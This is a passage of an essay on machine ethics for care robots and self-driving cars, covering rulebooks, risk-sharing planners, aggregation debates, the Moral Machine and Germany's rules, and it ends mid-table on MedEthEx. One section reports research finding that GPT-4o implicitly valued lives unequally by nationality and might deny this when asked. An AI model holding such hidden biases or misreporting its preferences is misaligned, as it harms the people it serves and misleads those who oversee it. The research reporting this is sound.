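The robot isn't told what a request is for, because patients could then mark every request as urgent. For each option, Baum and colleagues therefore multiply the probability of each possible case by the importance of the principle that would apply, and add up the results.

Suppose a request has a 1% chance of being an emergency, such as a stopped heart, in which case the principle favoring an answer has importance 100. There is a 99% chance that the request is trivial, in which case a principle favoring recharging has importance 2. Recharging scores 1.98 and answering scores 1, so the robot recharges. If the importance of emergencies is 200, answering scores 2 and the robot answers. If it is infinite, the robot answers every request until its battery dies. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that finite weights cannot guarantee that the robot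 will always attempt a rescue. They accept this for many settings, but want firmer guarantees for systems such as autonomous weapons.

### Rulebooks

Driverless-car engineers have done the most practical work on ranking, because a car on a public road often has to break one rule to keep another. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company.

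In a rulebook, each rule is a formula that measures how badly an outcome breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, a score of 1 for any speeding would be nearly useless, because a car that had to break the limit would get the same score however fast it went. A better score is the time spent above the limit multiplied by the greatest excess speed. For collisions with people, the score is the kinetic energy that reaches their bodies, so a car that cannot avoid a crash still slows down. The rules don't forbid any outcome outright, because sometimes every available outcome is terrible and the car has to take the least bad one.

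The designers then partially order the rules. In one example, a car comes up behind an obstacle and has four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked? | Leaves its lane? | Too close to the obstacle? | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a* | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| *b* | No | No | Yes | Second |
| *c* | No | Yes | No | Third |
| *d* | No | Yes | No | Longest |

The rulebook ranks not getting blocked highest and path length lowest. Lane-keeping and clearance come in between, and neither ranks above the other. Path *a* loses to all the others, and *d* loses to *c*, which is otherwise the same but shorter. That leaves *b*, which passes close to the obstacle, and *c*, which crosses the line. The rulebook leaves these two unranked. The car takes *b* if an engineer ranks lane-keeping above clearance, and *c* if the engineer ranks clearance higher.

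Censi and colleagues see such gaps as useful because they let people divide up the decisions. A regulator could fix the top of the rulebook and leave the rest to manufacturers, who may add a ranking between two unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank (for instance into a weighted sum), or add a new rule at the bottom. The paper proves that none of these changes can reverse a preference the rulebook already contained. Developers complete the order before the car drives, so the car never has to deal with an unranked pair.

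One of their experiments shows how much the order matters. The car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. Braking as hard as it is allowed to, it needs about 12.9 metres to stop, so it will hit one of them. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerves into the oncoming lane, because the longer path gives it more room to brake and it hits more slowly. When avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault ranks above avoiding other collisions, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving the wrong way. Under this second rulebook, the car avoids blame but crashes at a higher speed. That might suit an insurer, but it is hard to see why the people in the cars should prefer it. Censi and colleagues say that engineers should not set priorities about safety and liability, and that these need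 public debate.

Their production code had about 15 rules. They estimated that fully covering driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups, including a rule against scaring farm animals.

The 2019 rulebooks scored outcomes that had already happened, so they did not address the problem of small risks. One of the original team has since added a risk limit to each rule. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, replaces a rule's score with

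*r*_risk = max(*ρ* − *γ*, 0)

where *ρ* is the risk of breaking the rule and *γ* is the amount that the designer tolerates. Designers can choose for each rule whether *ρ* means the average violation, the worst case, or the average of the worst few per cent of cases.

In the medicine example, if *γ* for injuries is 0.001, both options score 0, so the robot compares lateness and delivers. If *γ* is 0.00015, delivering scores 0.00005 and waiting scores 0, so the robot waits. The top rule no longer decides every case, because risks below the limit count as exact ties. Wongpiromsarn proves that the resulting preferences are never circular. But the limits apply to one plan at a time, so small risks can still add up over many plans, as in Jackson and Smith's argument.

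Other recent work is about finding good plans once the rules are set. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) covers path search, and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) covers controlling a system when outcomes are uncertain. In *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026), several vehicles plan at once, each with its own partially ordered preferences.

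It is more doubtful that any one order is right for all driving. *ScenicRules* (2026) compared a rulebook's verdicts with human judgements about driving and found that they agreed in about 80% of cases. The paper attributes much of the remaining gap to disagreement among people. But orders fitted to particular scenarios matched human judgements better than a single order did. In one scenario, the standard rulebook favoured evasive moves such as lane changes, to keep more distance from other vehicles, while the best-fitting order put predictability to other drivers above that extra distance. Some improvement was to be expected, because choosing an order separately for each scenario allows a closer fit to the data. Still, the reversal makes sense, since a sudden lane change may gain only half a metre and startle nearby drivers.

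### A planner that shares out risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) combines three of the four methods. At each time step, its program generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each creates for every road user, including the car's occupants. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1.

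The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, this is

Δ*v*_A = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos *α*)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500-kilogram car at 10 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist doing 5, and the cyclist and bicycle weigh 100 kilograms, the cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 metres per second and the car's by only 0.3. The program leaves out age, sex and damage to property.

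The program then applies a risk limit. If any paths are within the limit, the car chooses among them by a weighted sum of risk, travel time and comfort. If none are, it chooses by risk alone, which amounts to giving safety strict priority in an emergency.

The risk part of the sum is itself a weighted mixture of four principles:

- **Total risk:** the average risk over all road users should be low.
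- **Equality:** the average difference in risk between any two road users should be small.
- **Worst harm:** the greatest harm that anyone could suffer should be small, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility:** the risk to a person who caused the danger counts for somewhat less, though never for nothing.

The fourth principle would matter in a case like the Tempe crash, since a pedestrian who crosses illegally would get less weight. Geisslinger and colleagues did not test this principle, because the simulated traffic did not react to the car. The next section covers whether a car may trade one person's risk against another's.

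They ran the planner with equal weights on total risk, equality and worst harm, but this may not give the three equal influence. In an invented case, keeping right gives the car's passenger a risk of 0.001 and a cyclist 0.003, and the worst possible harm is 0.6. Keeping left gives them 0.0025 and 0.002, but the worst harm is 0.8, from a collision with a truck. Total risk is lower on the right, while risk is shared more equally on the left. If the program simply added up the three numbers, worst harm would determine nearly every choice, because 0.6 and 0.8 are so much larger than the other values. The formula therefore raises worst harm to a power, which shrinks it. Changing that power from 20 to 40 moves the car from right to left, even though the weights stay the same.

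For his thesis, Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, got the weights from an online survey. The 247 usable respondents were mostly young German men, so they hardly represent road users in general. Their average weights were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for worst harm and 11.7% for equality, but individual answers varied enormously. He then ran several versions of the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, many of them deliberately dangerous, and added up the harm from all the crashes:

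| What the planner minimises | Own car | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists among them | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No risk terms | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Own risk only | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Survey mixture | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

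Compared with the selfish planner, the survey mixture cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half. But harm to the car's own occupants rose by 0.51 and harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, so total harm barely changed.

The mixture also performed about the same as minimising total risk alone, which did slightly better overall and slightly worse for pedestrians and cyclists. Minimising only the worst harm was nearly as bad as having no risk terms at all, presumably because it ignores how likely each harm is. These totals come from a limited number of crashes, so the small differences may be due to chance.

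The risk limit had a larger effect than the choice between selfish and ethical weights. A limit of 0.00001 reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but at a tighter limit of 0.000001, harm rose to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this rise to the simulation, in which other vehicles don't brake for a car that slows down or stops. Real drivers usually would, but being too cautious can also be dangerous in real traffic.

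In the latest work on this kind of planner, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that Geisslinger's planner considers risk only from the car's own perspective, although a collision may be worse for one party and one driver may see less than another. The objection about unequal harm seems unfair, since the planner's harm formula does depend on each party's mass. They are right, though, that drivers may not see the same things. If a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its own sensors may show the manoeuvre to be safe while the other driver has no idea it is coming.

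Tolksdorf and colleagues tested three planners on 683 simulated scenarios. A selfish planner minimised the risk to the car, estimated from the car's perspective. An altruistic planner minimised the risk to other road users, estimated from theirs, and a third minimised the average of the two. Compared with the selfish planner, the averaging planner raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner did worst overall because it put the car in a lot of danger for little extra benefit to anyone else. The researchers had to set other drivers' uncertainty about the car by hand, since few good models of it exist yet. They also measured estimated risk, which the planners were minimising, rather than harm from crashes.

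### Values without a common scale

A weighted sum requires a rate for trading, say, privacy against safety. Some philosophers deny that such a rate exists. They call two values incommensurable if no common scale measures both, and Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that two options can be such that neither is better and they are not equally good.

The usual argument for this relies on a small improvement to one option. Suppose a resident can have a camera in her bathroom, which would detect a fall, or no camera, which protects her privacy, and neither seems better. If the two options were exactly equal, any small advantage would settle the matter, so she should choose the camera if she were offered a free bar of soap with it. Almost nobody would find the soap decisive, so the options don't seem to have been equal.

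Philosophers disagree about what follows. Ruth Chang thinks that such options are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. John Broome thinks that "better than" is vague in these cases, in the way that "bald" is. A defender of weights could say that the resident has an exchange rate but doesn't know it precisely.

Geisslinger's survey gives the defender some support, at least where the principles all concern risk. For 80.6% of respondents, a single set of weights could account for all nine answers, whereas random answers would fit only about 7% of the time. But different people needed very different weights. All the questions were also about physical risk, which already has a rough common scale, so questions that weigh privacy against safety would be a harder test.

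A robot has to act even when philosophers disagree. It can begin by discarding any option that another one beats, as the rulebook discarded paths *a* and *d*. This may not eliminate many options. If two unranked interests are both scored finely, nearly every option will be slightly better than the next on one interest and slightly worse on the other.

Picking at random from the remaining options is defensible once but can go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose the resident has an alarm pendant and no camera. In the morning the robot replaces the pendant with a camera, which leaves her neither better nor worse off. In the evening it removes the camera, which again leaves her neither better nor worse off than just before. But she is now worse off than when she started, because she has lost the pendant and gained nothing. To prevent this, the robot needs to keep a record of the options it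 has given up and reject any option that is worse than one of them.

When only one person's interests are at stake, it is better to ask her. She can choose between her own privacy and safety without believing that the two can be measured on the same scale, and her choice gives the robot guidance that no formula could. The robot can't ask her while she is lying on the bathroom floor, so staff should ask when she moves in and again after her first fall.

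## When people's interests conflict, whose should come first?

A resident can decide how much privacy to give up for her own safety, but her choice can't settle a conflict between her safety and her neighbour's. Suppose they both fall at the same moment, at opposite ends of a corridor. Both call out, and the robot can reach only one of them before a nurse arrives.

Winfield's wheeled robot dithered in much the same position because its designers had given it no rule for choosing. One possible rule is a lottery, in which the robot picks a resident at random, goes to that person and doesn't draw again on the way. Each resident gets a 50% chance, and neither can complain of favouritism. But a lottery would be absurd if the robot could see that one of them was bleeding heavily.

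Another possible rule is to go to whoever is nearest. This works well when the robot has time to help both people. If a woman is 5 metres away, a man is 40 metres away in the other direction, and the robot moves at half a metre per second, going to her first makes her wait 10 seconds and him 100. Going to him first makes him wait 80 seconds and her 170. When the robot can help only one of them, nearness matters much less, and always choosing the nearest person becomes unfair over time. If the robot's charger is outside room 1, the person in room 30 will lose nearly every time. Moving the charger every night would remove most of that bias.

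Hospitals usually put the worst-off first. But a dying man whom nobody can save may lose nothing by waiting, so the robot should compare what each person would lose by waiting.

A sensible robot would probably go first to whoever stands to lose more by waiting, consider distance only where it affects that loss, and draw lots when the difference is too small for it to measure.

### Should the numbers count?

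Now suppose two people have fallen at one end of the corridor and one at the other, all equally badly hurt. Most people would send the robot to the two. The philosopher John Taurek denied that anyone has to. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagined having a drug that could save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who need a fifth each. His argument runs roughly as follows:

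1. If the drug belonged to David, he could keep it for himself without wronging the five.
2. If it belonged to me and David were my friend, I could give it to him, because I may care about his life as he does.
3. If everyone had a duty to prevent the deaths of the five because those deaths were worse, my liking for David would be far too feeble to cancel it.
4. So, special obligations aside, nobody has a duty to save the five.

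David asks anyone who says that five deaths are worse than one, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose one life, as David would, and nobody would suffer five times that loss. Taurek would toss a coin if all six were strangers to him, and he would do the same if there were fifty people on one side.

The weak point is the step from what David may do to what a rescuer may do. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, tested this step with a choice between one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. Perhaps the second stranger may save his own arm rather than give it up for the first stranger's life. It hardly follows that we may save his arm and let the first stranger die, since we would give up nothing by saving the life instead. Taurek accepted that we may save the arm, which most people will find hard to believe.

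A robot is even further from David's position, because it has no life to protect and no friends to prefer. Taurek also allowed for special obligations, as with a coast guard captain whose boat belongs to all the islanders. He accepts that the captain may have to rescue the larger group, because each islander had reason to agree to that policy beforehand. A care-home robot is much more like that boat than like the privately owned drug in Taurek's example.

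Suppose six residents know that one day five of them will be in danger at one end of the building and one at the other, and each is equally likely to be the one alone. If the robot always goes to the five, each resident's chance of rescue is 5/6, or 83%. If it tosses a coin, the chance is 50%. Course notes from Pomona College raise the possibility of a lottery in which each person has an equal ticket. If the robot drew one of the six names and saved everyone at that person's end, the chance would be 5/6 × 5/6 + 1/6 × 1/6, or about 72%. All six should therefore agree to a rule of saving the five, but someone who lives alone in the annexe should not, because she already knows she would be the one alone.

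In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon defended saving the larger group without adding up losses. If a robot can save only one of two people, their claims are tied. If a second person joins one side and the robot still tosses a coin, she can object that it has decided exactly as it would have without her. To give her life any weight, the robot has to let her claim break the tie. Critics answer that her claim breaks the tie only in combination with the claim of the person beside her, which looks like adding up losses.

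*Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* takes a middle position. It accepts that the number of people saved matters, but suggests that it may still be right to toss a coin when choosing between saving a group of 1,000,000 people and another of 1,000,001, because giving everyone a chance can matter more than saving one extra life.

### One broken hip and many bruises

A stage collapses at a summer fair and bruises 200 visitors. Indoors, a woman has broken her hip. The robot can either stay with her until the ambulance comes or hand out ice packs. If a broken hip counts as 100 and a bruise as 1, a robot that simply adds up harm will leave her on the floor and hand out ice packs, because the bruises total 200.

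In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) argued that numbers matter, but that we may add up claims only if each is strong enough to be relevant to the strongest claim on the other side. This fits the judgments of many people, who would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, yet would not let anyone die to prevent any number of very minor harms. The view rests on what a person could decently ask for. Someone might reasonably want to keep her legs even if a stranger died as a result, but she could not decently ask a stranger to die to spare her a headache.

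Suppose that a broken wrist counts as 40, and that a claim is relevant if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest one against it. The views then give these results:

| | One hip or two hips | One hip or 200 bruises | One hip or three wrists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add up all harm | Two hips | Bruises | Wrists |
| Taurek | Toss a coin | Hip | Hip |
| Scanlon's tie-breaker alone | Two hips | Hip | Hip |
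| Voorhoeve | Two hips | Hip | Wrists |

Taurek thought it natural to compare the one person's pain with that of each other person separately, but he did not claim that we have a duty to help whoever would suffer most. Scanlon's tie-breaker has no effect in the last two columns because a hip injury and a wrist injury aren't equally serious. But Scanlon was tempted by something like Voorhoeve's view for harms of nearly equal weight.

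Voorhoeve's answers seem the best of the four, but they can form a cycle, which would be a problem for a programmer. This happens if we add a third group of eleven people with sprained ankles, at 12 each. The three wrists (120) come before the hip (100). The eleven ankles (132) come before the wrists, since 12 is more than a quarter of 40. But 12 is less than a quarter of 100, so the ankles don't count against the hip, and the hip comes before the ankles. If the calls came in one after another, the robot could go from the hip to the wrists to the ankles and back to the hip. It would need a rule for choosing among all three groups at once, and perhaps another to stop it from abandoning someone it had started to help.

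### The Moral Machine

Researchers can ask the public about such cases instead of arguing about them. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest attempt to do this. On the experiment's website, players chose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill by letting it go straight on or making it swerve. Each session had 13 cases. The researchers varied nine factors across the cases, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. They collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

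Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also preferred, less strongly, to spare women, fit people and people of high status.

The researchers then grouped 130 countries by how their players answered. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" group, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a "Southern" group of mostly Latin American countries. Southern players also favoured women and fit people more strongly, but had a weaker preference for humans over pets. Players in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those in countries with more economic inequality distinguished more between people of high and low status.

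The players chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries. The cases were also unrealistically clear. A player knew for certain that the figure on the left was an elderly woman and that she would die, whereas the real systems described earlier often failed to detect that anyone was there.

Players also had no option to treat people equally. Bigman and Gray (2020) gave some of their British and American respondents that option in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. Of those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. When the third option was available, 97.9% wanted the car to treat men and women equally, and about 80% wanted it to treat children and the elderly equally.

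In a published reply, Awad and colleagues pointed out that "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. They also had unpublished answers from 585,531 players who set a slider for each preference and could leave it in the middle. Most still favoured the young, the larger group and people crossing legally, but on social status they now chose equality. This is fairly good evidence that the preference for the young is real. However, each slider started at a position estimated from the player's earlier choices, which may have influenced the result.

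Even if the preference is real, it doesn't follow that cars should act on it. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the website made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might reveal a bias, but nobody would take that as a reason to build racist cars. Awad and colleagues agree that public opinion shouldn't necessarily decide policy, but they argue that governments still need to know it. People may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant, and any government that gives children no priority will have to explain itself when a car kills one. These are good reasons to run surveys, but they show only that policymakers need to plan around public opinion, not that it determines what is right.

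### Germany's rules for unavoidable accidents

The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, whose fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and a bishop, published twenty rules in 2017. Rules 7 to 9 concern accidents that a car can no longer avoid.

Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, so a car must accept damage to either if that prevents injury to a person. The commission knew that this could sometimes do more harm than good, since hitting a road tanker might cause an oil spill and hitting the wrong installation might cut off a city's electricity, which could injure many more people. The commission adopted the rule anyway because engineers can implement it and it should give the right answer in most cases.

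Rule 8 covers true dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. According to the commission, no one can standardise these decisions, or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable", because they depend too much on the situation. German law forbids a driver to kill one person to save several others, but a court may later decide that he was not to blame. Judges reach such verdicts knowing all the circumstances, and the commission doubted that anyone could turn them into instructions written in advance. It wanted an independent public agency to study accidents and collect the lessons.

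A self-driving car will do something in a dilemma even if no one has standardised its response. If its makers write no rule for the case, the outcome will depend on whatever the rest of its software happens to do.

Rule 9 bans distinctions based on personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, explained in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that a car may not choose between a child and an older person on such grounds, because human dignity is inviolable. The rule conflicts with the Moral Machine players' preference for the young.

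The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving also forbids setting victims off against one another, yet allows general programming to reduce the number of injuries. It reconciled the two with an argument much like the one about the coast guard. When engineers write the program, nobody knows who the victims will be, so a policy of fewer injuries can be in everyone's interest if it lowers each road user's risk equally. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination. But a car may not kill a bystander to save several people who are already in its path. When everyone involved is already in danger and the car can only affect how many die, the commission thought it reasonable to save as many as possible, but could not reach full agreement.

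A care home would need to adapt the ban on considering personal features. If a robot must bump into either a healthy visitor or an unsteady man in his eighties, it should bump into the visitor, because the same knock could break the old man's hip. A strict ban on considering physical constitution would stop the robot from choosing on that basis. A better rule would let the robot use age and frailty to predict how badly someone will be hurt, but not to decide how much that person's life is worth.

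### Merging several people's rankings

Instead of one committee's rules, a robot could follow the wishes of the people it serves. Suppose three residents share a robot that has one free hour, and they rank three ways to use it:

| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | Music | Cards | Reading aloud |
| Ben | Cards | Reading aloud | Music |
| Cleo | Reading aloud | Music | Cards |

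Ada and Cleo prefer music to cards, Ada and Ben prefer cards to reading, and Ben and Cleo prefer reading to music. Each resident's ranking is sensible, but every option loses to another by two votes to one, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. If the robot puts music against cards first and then the winner against reading, it will read aloud. If it starts with cards against reading and then puts the winner against music, it will play music.

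The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options, and we want a method that turns any set of individual rankings into one group ranking with no circles. We might also want it to meet three conditions:

- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
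- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

Arrow's theorem is that no method can do all of this. Every way of merging people's rankings has to give up something.

Counting points, for example, avoids circles but breaks the second condition. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) describe a case with five options. Half the voters rank them x, u, v, y, w and the other half y, w, x, u, v. Each option gets 4 points for first place, down to 0 for last, and x beats y by 6 points to 5. If u and v, which nobody was going to choose, are removed, first place is worth 2 points and y beats x by 3 points to 2, although no voter has changed their mind. A robot using this method might help a different person because of an option it was never going to take.

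Noothigattu and colleagues nevertheless proposed automating such decisions by vote, using data from the Moral Machine website. Their system works in four steps:

1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes.
2. A program estimates how much weight each voter gives to each feature of an outcome, such as the number of children killed.
3. It averages the weights of all the voters.
4. In an emergency, the car scores its available options with the average weights and takes the best.

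The system uses 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people. It gives each outcome one score that doesn't depend on the other options, so its rankings can't be circular, and removing an option can't change the order of the rest. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, which covers methods that use only people's rankings. The system also averages numbers that are supposed to show how much each feature matters to each voter.

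Those numbers can override a majority. In an invented case with three voters, a car must kill either two pedestrians or three passengers:

| | Each pedestrian | Each passenger | Two pedestrians | Three passengers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voter 1 | −3 | −1 | −6 | −3 |
| Voter 2 | −2 | −1 | −4 | −3 |
| Voter 3 | −1 | −2.5 | −2 | −7.5 |
| Average | −2 | −1.5 | −4 | −4.5 |

Two of the three voters would sacrifice the passengers, but the car kills the pedestrians because the third voter's two scores are much further apart. The program infers these weights from how consistently people choose, so a large weight may mean only that someone answered consistently.

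With real data, the averages rarely went wrong in this way. They picked the same winner as a points vote among the modelled voters in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. Those figures don't measure whether the decisions are ethical or whether the modelled voters resemble the real ones. Each person answered only about 14 questions, while the program had to estimate 23 weights. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged this, and also questioned whether sex and profession should be features. They meant the system only for cases where every technical and legal solution had failed.

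*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines (2022)* objects to going from describing people's preferences to automating decisions with them. Awad had called the original experiment purely descriptive, but he and two of his coauthors on it also helped write the voting proposal. The objection is strongest when strangers vote on who should die. A related project with a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food seems much easier to defend. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff voted on how to allocate food that they themselves handled, and many answered up to 100 questions. A care home could similarly let residents vote on how the robot spends its free hour, but not on which resident's fall it should ignore.

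### Whose orders should a robot follow?

People also give robots conflicting orders. Asimov's Second Law requires robots to obey human beings in general, so it doesn't settle whose order to follow when two people disagree. In one of his stories, two robots named George ranked people by merit and ended up putting themselves first.

A designer might instead rank people by position, with the owner at the top, then staff, residents and strangers. But suppose a daughter buys a robot for her mother and tells it to report everything her mother eats, and her mother tells it not to. The daughter paid for the robot, but the reports would be about her mother's own meals.

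It works better to divide up the subjects on which each person may give orders:

| Person | What they can decide | What they cannot decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resident | Who touches her, who enters her room, what others learn about her | Whether the robot neglects somebody else |
| Nurse | Which medicine the robot brings, and which call it answers first | Whether a competent patient swallows the medicine |
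| Owner | What the robot is for, and when it goes for repair | What happens in a resident's bathroom |
| Stranger | Whether the robot touches or follows him | Where it takes the heart tablets |

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving made the same distinction about medicine, saying that a care robot may lay out a patient's tablets but must not force her to take them. The next section explains Robin Murphy and David Woods's proposed law for robots, which is based on people's roles.

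The unsteady man in the corridor has told the robot to leave him alone. If his son tells it to hold the man's elbow, the robot should still obey the man, because it is his body. But if the man orders it to stay out of the corridor, it should follow the nurse's order to deliver the tablets, because everyone shares the corridor.

Giving people authority over different subjects won't settle every conflict. Two nurses of equal rank may send the robot to different rooms. If both tasks can wait, it should tell each nurse about the other's order and let them decide where it goes first. If neither can wait, it should go where delay would do more harm.

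"Stop" deserves special treatment. It makes sense for the robot to halt when anyone shouts it, even a child, because that person may have seen a danger the robot has missed. But a bored visitor could then keep the heart tablets from arriving, so after halting, the robot should check the scene, call a nurse, and continue if there is no danger and the person has no authority over the delivery. All of this assumes that the robot knows who is speaking, and a man in the corridor who says he is a doctor may not be one.

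### Rankings that nobody chose

Newer robots sometimes use a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, to decide what to do. The model may already favour some people over others, although no designer, committee or voter chose that ranking.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure such preferences. They showed models two descriptions of the world, such as different numbers of people saved in different countries, and made them answer "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the order reversed and fitted a score to every outcome. For *N* lives in country *X*, they fitted the curve

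*U* = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

with separate values of *a* and *b* for each country. They could then work out how many lives in one country had the same score as one life in another. If *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan than for the United States, one Japanese life scores the same as e^2.3, or about 10, American lives. That is roughly the rate they reported for GPT-4o, at the time one of OpenAI's main models. They also found that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and those above lives in the United States, though it might deny any such preference if someone asked it directly.

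The researchers calculated the ten-to-one rate from GPT-4o's many answers to the question of which state of the world it would prefer. They did not test whether it would abandon ten Americans in an actual rescue. A model could take the question as asking which piece of news is better, and its answer might then depend on what it expected to happen anyway.

One critic reran the experiment with a reworded question, and GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. Mazeika himself reported that letting models reason before they answered brought the rates much closer to equality. Another group found that adding a neutral option could greatly change a model's apparent preferences, as it had with Bigman and Gray's human respondents. But a later replication still found large differences by race and sex in all but one of the newer models it tested. So the bias doesn't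 seem to be unique to GPT-4o, but its size depends heavily on how researchers test for it.

Forcing a one-word answer may be part of the problem. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models (2026)* tested models on financial choices and found that their choices were fairly coherent but affected by an option's position in the list. Adding an option that was plainly worse than another often changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. The points vote failed in a similar way when u and v dropped out.

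It is also unclear how well these scores predict what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues found that when asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer they had scored highest more than 60% of the time. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives (2026)* compared work that models produced for outcomes they had scored high and low, including lives saved in different countries, and found no clear difference in quality across 8,400 blind comparisons. This is only mildly reassuring about robots, because a model that doesn't try harder for a favoured group might still choose to rescue that group first.

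Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a citizens' assembly. After they retrained a small model, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But a language model simulated the citizens from census profiles, so calling the result democratic would be an exaggeration.

Anyone who puts a language model in a care robot can check for this kind of bias by describing the same scene many times, with two people on the floor and identical injuries, and changing only the names or nationalities. If the robot's choice changes with them, the model is using information it should ignore. The designers could also leave nationality out of the description the model receives, although a name or an accent may still reveal it.

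## Where does human judgement enter a rule-based system?

Designers who keep a person's nationality out of the description a robot receives make a moral judgement before the robot encounters anyone. Judgement here means deciding how a rule applies, or which of two rules prevails, when no further rule settles the question. The builders of a rule-based system use it to choose which features of a situation count, grade how strongly each is present, and weigh the grades against one another. They also use it to pick the cases a program learns from and to decide when the robot must stop and ask.

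Most of these choices are hidden in code. They are easiest to see in the programs of Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, the philosopher who defended Asimov's robot Andrew, because the two published many of their numbers.

### Ross's seven duties

The Andersons started with utilitarianism. The user of their program, Jeremy, entered how pleasant an action would be for each person (from −2 to 2) and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplied the two numbers for each person and added up the results. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) concluded that a machine could do this arithmetic at least as well as a person, but they abandoned the theory because it could permit killing one person to save five.

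They turned instead to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that we have several basic duties. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each one holds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. He listed seven:

- **Fidelity:** keep your promises.
- **Reparation:** make up for wrongs you have done.
- **Gratitude:** return favours.
- **Justice:** treat people as they deserve.
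- **Beneficence:** do good.
- **Non-maleficence:** avoid doing harm.
- **Self-improvement:** develop your own abilities.

If you have promised to meet a friend and on the way you pass somebody hurt in a crash, you should stop and help. The promise still matters, so you owe your friend an explanation.

Ross gave no complete ranking of the duties, though he thought avoiding harm usually outweighs doing good. He held that when duties conflict, we have to decide which is weightier in the particular case. Anderson and colleagues objected that people could then excuse almost anything by declaring the convenient duty the most important. They wanted to keep Ross's duties and add a procedure for choosing between them.

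### A patient refuses treatment

Their program MedEthEx advises health workers on a single dilemma. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a doctor has recommended, should the doctor accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind?

Anderson and colleagues took the duties of non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy from a standard textbook of medical ethics. An ethicist grades how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, from −2 to +2. Trying again to change the patient's mind always gets −1 for autonomy. Accepting the patient's decision gets +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of both outside pressure and inner constraints such as pain, the effects of medication, or irrational fears that will probably pass.

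The ethicists supplied verdicts on four cases. The last three columns give the right action's grade minus the wrong action's grade:

| Case | Verdict | Harm avoided | Good done | Autonomy |
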